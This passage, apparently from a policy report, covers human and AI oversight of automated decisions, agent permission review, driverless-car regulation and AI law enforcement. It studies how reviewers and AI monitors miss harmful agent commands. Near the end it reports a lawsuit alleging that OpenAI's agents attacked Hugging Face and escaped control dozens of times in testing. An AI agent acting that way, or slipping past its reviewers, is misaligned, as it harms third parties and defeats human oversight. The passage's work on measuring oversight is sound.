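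People sometimes agree with a wrong machine because they would have made the same mistake without it, which is not automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62 to 75 per cent. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 per cent of the time. Doctors who could not see it still gave that diagnosis 39 per cent of the time, because some cases misled both the doctor and the assistant. The difference could be due to chance. The research team included someone from the company that makes the assistant.

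The evidence from public administration is more mixed. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the general public. Their training may not be the reason, because cadets differ from the public in many ways.

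People can also miss a pattern of errors that is invisible in any single case. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one programmed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time has little chance of noticing that a tool marks down women, so the employer has to look for this in the overall results.

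### Overriding good advice

Reviewers can also intervene too often. American judges who set bail often receive an algorithm's score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city where the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that lenient judges did not look worse simply for releasing more people.

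On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm. In a survey, these judges reported giving more weight to information the algorithm did not have, such as a defendant's mental health and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

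*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about the algorithm. It analysed a randomised trial of a different bail score, which tended to be harsher than the judges when the two disagreed. The score did not make the judges more accurate, and replacing them with it would have made decisions worse. Whether officials should be free to override a score therefore depends on the score and the officials involved. An agency should measure how well both perform, and could ask for a second opinion when an official with a poor record wants to override.

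### The argument that oversight rules do harm

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, others emphasise officials' discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them can make matters worse:

1. People cannot reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes.
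2. The promise of human oversight nevertheless reassures the public and officials, so governments adopt algorithms that are too flawed to use.
3. When such an algorithm harms someone, the blame falls on the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake, although the agency's leaders and the vendor chose and designed the system.

The third step happened in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

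Green's first claim is a little too strong. Some judges improve on an algorithm, and Green cites a study of a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The second claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows which algorithms governments would have rejected if they could not promise human oversight. Green does not conclude that machines should decide alone. Green thinks an agency should improve an algorithm or stop using it if officials would have to override it frequently to make it acceptable. Green would also require the agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review before adopting the system. Requiring this evidence is also a good answer to the problem of blame, because an insurer whose own test found that employees miss most wrong refusals would struggle to justify accusing one employee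 of carelessness for missing one.

### Ways to improve review

A better interface can direct a reviewer's attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases. Some doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from three other AI models' assessments. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The benefit depends on the other models detecting the error, and a green light on bad advice might make doctors more likely to accept it.

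Explanations are less dependable. Walter (2023) describes an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people recognise a biased algorithm, but Green cites other experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Developers should therefore test the explanations they plan to use.

A second reader helps if the two people work separately. If each catches 60 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, 16 per cent get past both. A second reader who can see that a colleague has already approved the case may add much less. Reading everything twice is also expensive, so it makes sense to reserve second readings for the riskiest cases. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, led by Kristina Lång, AI sorted the scans so that two radiologists read the riskiest and one read the rest. This found 29 per cent more cancers than having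 two radiologists read every scan, with 44 per cent less reading.

Employers can also plant test cases, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. This measures how many errors reviewers catch and helps keep them alert. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. Planted cases must resemble real errors, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

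All these measures can be tested before a system goes into use. The insurer could give its employees 2,000 old claims with known answers, under a normal workload, and compare their final decisions with the software's. If wrong refusals fell only from 3 to 2.5 per cent, the employees would be correcting one error in six. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make oversight possible, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Setting one for serious errors would make the duty much easier to enforce.

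### Approving an agent's actions

An agent can request permission hundreds of times a day, often in the form of technical commands. If the insurer's agent makes 200 requests a day and 1 per cent are harmful, it will make 12 harmful requests in a six-day week. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of them will let about five through. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take the reviewer an hour and 40 minutes every day.

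The figure of 60 per cent is close to the result of a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People without a software background supervised an agent that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of the approvals were reasonable, since most people were happy to let the agent call the airport and confirm a flight. But the session was short and unwanted actions were frequent, so real users may well be less attentive.

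Letting people set rules in advance did not help. Participants who could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who decided on each action individually. The participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when prompted.

A much larger test produced a far lower catch rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At 13.6 per cent, about ten of the 12 harmful requests in the example would get through. The testers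 were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing permission requests with an automatic reviewer.

Users of the agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests, though a perfect reviewer in the example would approve 99 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. People seem to pay more attention to a few questions about the agent's plans than to a stream of individual commands.

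Many users let AI agents run without manually approving any of their actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may be supervising more efficiently by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

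Human oversight works only if the people doing it can see the faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the basic checks. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 per cent of these tasks in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Employers therefore cannot rely on reviewers' own confidence to tell them whether oversight works.

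The wording of approval requests also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. Reviewers can judge "Delete 4,000 customer records" much more easily than a line of code that has this effect. The insurer should ask its staff to approve only a few important actions, describe the consequences of each, and use ordinary code to enforce fixed limits on the rest.

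### AI systems that review other AI systems

The alternative to constant requests for permission is often a second AI system that checks each action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, notes that users may have little or no control over this reviewer. Its great advantage is that it does not tire. In the study of paid testers, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. At that rate, about one of the 12 harmful requests in the weekly example would get through. Real requests may be harder to judge than the commands in the study, which researchers chose because they were clearly dangerous.

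A person and an AI reviewer together may do little better than the AI reviewer alone. In Anthropic's study, the AI reviewer missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught only six of them, or 5 per cent. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer blocked. Adding the testers would therefore have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

In one version of Yan's experiment, an AI reviewer examined every action and referred all seven unwanted ones to the user, but users approved 46 per cent of them. An AI reviewer should be able to block the most dangerous actions itself, so that a distracted user can't approve them.

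AI systems can also share mistakes, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. One system can also mislead another. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier check can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Measures that made the judge resist such claims also removed some helpful corrections.

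A less accurate second reviewer can be the better choice if it shares fewer of the first reviewer's errors. Suppose the first AI reviewer misses 11 per cent of harmful actions. Adding a second that is equally accurate, but catches only half of what the first misses, reduces the total missed to 5.5 per cent. Adding one that catches only 70 per cent of harmful actions, but whose errors are independent of the first's, reduces it to 3.3 per cent. A developer should therefore test reviewers together on the same planted cases, and choose the second by how many of the harmful actions missed by the first it catches.

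## Driverless cars, where all three instruments are used together

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to approve each turn. Regulators instead decide whether a company may put its cars on the road, collect reports of crashes, and limit where and when the cars may drive. They have had more practice regulating driverless cars than most other uses of AI. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes.

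### Who drives, and where

SAE International, an engineering association, divides automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any time |
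| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions | Nothing |

The levels describe how much attention a person must pay, not how safe the car is. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, and no Level 5 cars exist yet, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, also warns that many drivers trust Level 2 systems too much, which is another case of automation bias.

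A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as roads, speeds and weather. In 2018, Waymo received California's first permit for tests without a safety driver. The permit allowed driving by day and night on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).

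An operational design domain is a limit on decision scope. Ordinary code can enforce a ban on freeways by checking each planned route against a map, but a rule against entering closed lanes works only if the car recognises the cones that mark them.

### California's permits

A company needs permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or operate driverless cars in the state. Under rules adopted in April 2026, it must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer the cars to the public. It must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A taxi service also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

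Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities it serves have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car five times as dangerous would still have a 39 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The requirement can screen out only very bad systems, so the DMV has to rely on the safety case and on what happens after it grants the permit.

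The April rules let the DMV respond by limiting a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars drive. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. In an emergency, local officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct them to leave within two minutes.

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. At first they had to report even trivial damage, such as a scrape to a car's underside from entering a car park. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 set a $1,000 threshold for reporting crashes that only damage property, and extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five.

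The amendment brought the data closer to what human drivers report, but it removed the postcode of each crash from the form. Researchers need the postcode because some parts of a city are much more dangerous than others. According to Waymo, NHTSA restored the postcode in September 2025.

The order's main weakness is that companies do not have to report how far their cars have driven. Companies reported 927 crashes in 12 months, according to a California State Assembly document, but without mileage nobody can tell from that count whether any one company's cars are dangerous. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. California's new rules require mileage data, and IIHS wants a national system that requires it too.

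### Self-certification and type approval

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a car before sale, but it can test cars already on the market and order recalls. The federal standards cover things like brakes and airbags, and none includes a test of how well software drives. States have traditionally licensed human drivers, and California's permits do something similar for software.

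In Europe, a national authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone can sell it, a process called type approval. Under rules the EU adopted in 2022 for fully automated vehicles, the authority examines how the manufacturer manages safety, and the system must pass tests on tracks and public roads. International rules also require the manufacturer to seek further approval for software updates that affect the original approval.

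Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for self-driving. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and the safety principles must be written with the aim that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average human crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

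Type approval lets an authority refuse a dangerous design before it hurts anyone. Self-certification allows companies to learn from real traffic sooner and correct faults quickly, but it depends more on regulators finding out when something goes wrong.

### Cruise, 2023

The suspension of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, shows what happens when a company withholds that information:

1. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.
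2. The next day, Cruise staff met DMV officials but did not mention the dragging. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said that it had shown the full video.
3. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, and obtained the full video on 13 October.
4. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a safety driver. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later.

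A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting. The firm concluded that internet problems had probably kept the officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and it criticised Cruise's staff for not telling them what the video showed. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

The car's cameras recorded the dragging, but the DMV waited 11 days for the full video. A second agency with its own information helped where more sensors would not have, which is a good reason for regulators to share crash evidence. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA over the incomplete reports and $500,000 to resolve a criminal case. The loss of its permits was far more damaging, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

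### Waymo on the freeway, 2026

Three years later, the DMV acted against Waymo before anyone was hurt. The table draws on Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Entered freeway construction zones | Waymo paused freeway rides, then filed a federal recall report in June |
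| Late July | Returned to freeways | Waymo had updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes in eight incidents | Waymo kept its freeway service running |
| 5 November | Three entered a construction closure near Burlingame | The DMV later cited this in its order |
| 6 November | One tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic | An officer swerved in front of it |
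| 9 November | Entered closed lanes in three more incidents | The DMV acted two days later |
| 11 November | | The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways |
| 19 November | | Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars |

People outside the company noticed some of the problems immediately. In May, a passenger posted that a Waymo had "blasted through cones" and driven away from the police, SFist (2026) reported. In November, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass the police, according to Paoletto (2026).

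The DMV's order came six days after the Burlingame incident. It did not affect Waymo's service on city streets, so the DMV could address the danger without shutting down the whole business. The restriction will stay until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, as *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) explains. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

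A regulator should see evidence that a repair works before it lifts a restriction. Waymo went back to freeways in July after a software update, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

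Such evidence can be collected quickly when a fault is this frequent. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If the cars drove as much as before and the incidents were independent, two weeks without one would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If those tests cover a tenth as many miles each day as before, the same evidence would take 20 weeks. Testing the cars on staged closures would be quicker, provided the closures resembled real ones.

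Waymo's cars may still be safer on freeways than the people who will now drive there instead, but Waymo's published safety analysis excludes freeways, so it cannot be used to check this.

### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company's analysis implies about 180 crashes that injured somebody, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95 per cent, or roughly three crashes instead of 58.

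Waymo took data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It adjusted the human crash rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raised the human rate to include them. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

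Waymo has an interest in the result, but outside researchers found something similar. For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each crash report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers warn that reading every report by hand will not be feasible as fleets grow.

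Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people aboard to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82 per cent, and Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong. The evidence on deaths is much more limited. Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, as expected from RAND's calculation. The analysis also combines many versions of the software, so a good average could hide a dangerous update, and it includes no cities with much snow.

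It also excludes freeways, which account for 22 per cent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even an analysis that included freeways would not have revealed the problem in November, because none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision. Reports of near misses are therefore especially useful when a company moves to a new kind of road.

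### What general-purpose AI lacks

Several features of driving make this kind of regulation workable. One is that mistakes tend to happen in public. If a driverless car enters a construction site, workers, police and people with phones can see it. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, usually only the user sees it, and they may never learn that it was wrong.

Driving also has a human baseline, because police have recorded crashes for decades and governments estimate how many miles people drive. Researchers can also compare general-purpose AI with people on a few tasks, such as diagnosis. But for most tasks, nobody records human errors, such as how often human assistants send an email to the wrong person.

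Only a few companies run driverless taxis, just as only a few develop frontier models. But Waymo operates its own cars and could take the whole fleet off the freeways, whereas thousands of companies build products on other companies' models, and nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded.

A driverless car is in one place at a time, and its worst crash is likely to harm a few people. Regulators can therefore let a small fleet drive in one district, learn from its mistakes and then enlarge the area. A developer can likewise release an AI model to a few customers first, but that would be a poor way to learn whether the model can help someone start an epidemic, because the first failure could cause one.

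The DMV could close every freeway to Waymo because freeways are marked on maps. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a list of the websites, accounts and tools it may use, which ordinary code can enforce. A ban on helping with cyberattacks is more like a ban on entering closed lanes, because the system must first recognise that the ban applies. This can be difficult with cyberattacks, since a security engineer and a criminal may ask for exactly the same code.

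## Why the rules are hard to enforce

California's DMV knows which companies run driverless taxis because each needs a permit. Most authorities that enforce AI rules start with much less information. They have to find out which companies a rule covers, notice when one breaks it, prove the breach, and impose a remedy that changes the company's behavior.

Suppose a law requires insurers to test their claims software every month, and one insurer can save $200,000 a year by not testing. The regulator knows about half of the insurers that use such software, notices 40 per cent of the breaches among those, and can prove half of the breaches it notices. If the insurer doesn't test, it therefore has a 10 per cent chance of paying a fine each year. If it cares only about money, it will test only if the fine is above $2 million.

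### Which companies a rule covers

Lawmakers mostly use four kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | Example | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer can estimate it before training | Capable models that took less computing power |
| Revenue | SB 53's heavier duties apply above $500 million a year | Company accounts already record it | A small company with a dangerous model |
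| Spending | The proposed ASSURE Act applies above $100 million a year of frontier research | It covers a rich company that has no sales yet | A cheap copy of an expensive model |
| Use | The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses | It follows the likely harm | A company that describes its use differently |

Computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

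6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a third of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of California's threshold. A month after releasing V3, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with extra training in reasoning. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available, on several tests of mathematics and programming.

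The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. This is a sensible backstop, but somebody has to examine the model first. Thresholds based on use don't require measuring a model's ability, but they usually let the company decide whether its own use counts.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, shows how much that discretion can matter. Since July 2023, employers have had to post a summary of each audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other criterion, so two employers can use the same tool and only one may need an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the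 predominant role.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. But the researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. An employer with no visible audit report might use no tool covered by the law, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have posted the report where the students couldn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot count the employers that don't comply.

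In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues looked for every audit published up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection, and some employers had overwritten the previous year's audit with the new one. They found 116 audits, but found them for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law does not cover all such software.

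The published results may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. In *Null Compliance*, nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason to keep it private, because publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue. The fine for not complying is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

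Missing data can also make a result look better than it is, as Gerchick and colleagues show. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 50 women leave the question about sex blank, and the tool selects 15 of them. When they are included, the tool has selected 57 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.76.

New York City relied on complaints to find violations, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that an automated tool was used. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports two complaints in two years. The responsible agency's commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

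In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the agency's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. All 32 companies had published something, so neither review covered employers that had ignored the law.

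Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had hardly looked for violations, however, so not having found them is weak evidence of compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

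The agency has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. These changes should help the agency catch faulty audits, but they leave in place the definition that lets employers exempt themselves. Requiring every employer that uses software to rank applicants to file a short public entry, even if it claims an exemption, would let the agency check a random sample of those claims.

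Governments also struggle to list their own AI systems. A separate state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools.

### Staff, pay and access

National bodies that examine frontier models have far more expertise than a city agency, but only one of the three largest in the West can compel a developer to cooperate.

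| Body | Resources | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work on AI | Can demand documents and evaluate models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up its predecessor in 2024 | By agreement with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | By agreement with developers |

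The UK institute advertised research salaries of up to about £145,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Some people accept lower pay for public work, but an authority that trains good evaluators should expect to lose many of them. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, one writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

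In a letter about California's safety rules, OpenAI (2025) argued that states cannot do the kind of testing that national bodies can, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. This is a good argument for testing cyberattack and weapons abilities nationally, but a weaker one against state enforcement, since a state needs no classified information to check whether a company published a document it promised.

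### The first cases against frontier developers

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires little more than that a company adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about following it.

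*OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that OpenAI defended itself by citing the wording of its framework. The company said the disputed safeguards applied only to models with a kind of autonomy that its tests had not found in this one, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A law that holds companies to their own promises therefore gives them a reason to make those promises vague. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring each framework to state which test result triggers which safeguard.

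A violation is easier to prove when a document is missing. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A court could decide whether those assessments existed without interpreting a technical test.

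The largest case so far relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is conduct that endangers or interferes with the community at large, and a court can order whoever causes it to stop.

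The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations.

The dispute over evidence may matter as much as the attack itself. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, a state with legal powers obtained much less in about three months than the three outside investigators OpenAI invited received in six days. An authority needs a right to the original records, a short deadline for companies to produce them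 and a daily fine for delay.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Florida also used general law when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). These cases may take years to decide, but they support Dickinson's view that old legal principles can adapt to AI.

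### Fines, suspensions and recalls

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns that in less than an hour. If the chance of a fine is 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, the expected fine for a violation is at most $100,000, so the fine alone will not deter a company that could gain more by releasing a model a week early. Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter it, but both depend on somebody discovering the breach.

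The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for the same company. A percentage is better than a fixed amount because the fine grows with the company. But a percentage of little revenue is a small fine, so the EU's rule also allows fines of up to €15 million. Even a fine that large would not deter a company that would go bankrupt before paying it.

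Suspension is harder to treat as a business expense. If the $10 billion company depended on one model, each day of suspension would cost it about $27 million. But hospitals, schools and other businesses might depend on the model too, so a regulator may hesitate to suspend it except in an emergency. A narrower threat, such as a ban on new customers or on one dangerous tool, is more credible. California's DMV took this narrower approach when it barred Waymo from freeways and left its city service running.

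A suspension or recall cannot take a model away from people who have already downloaded its weights. Carmakers can recall cars because official registers list the owners and an unrepaired car is hard to hide on a public road, but a model's weights are a file that anyone can copy without leaving a record. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people who already had the file could keep using it and pass it on.

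An authority can still order large websites to stop hosting a dangerous model and penalise companies that sell services built on it. This would reduce casual use, though not use by someone who intends to commit a serious crime. For models that could help such a person, the effective time to enforce a rule is before the developer publishes the weights.

### State, federal and foreign law

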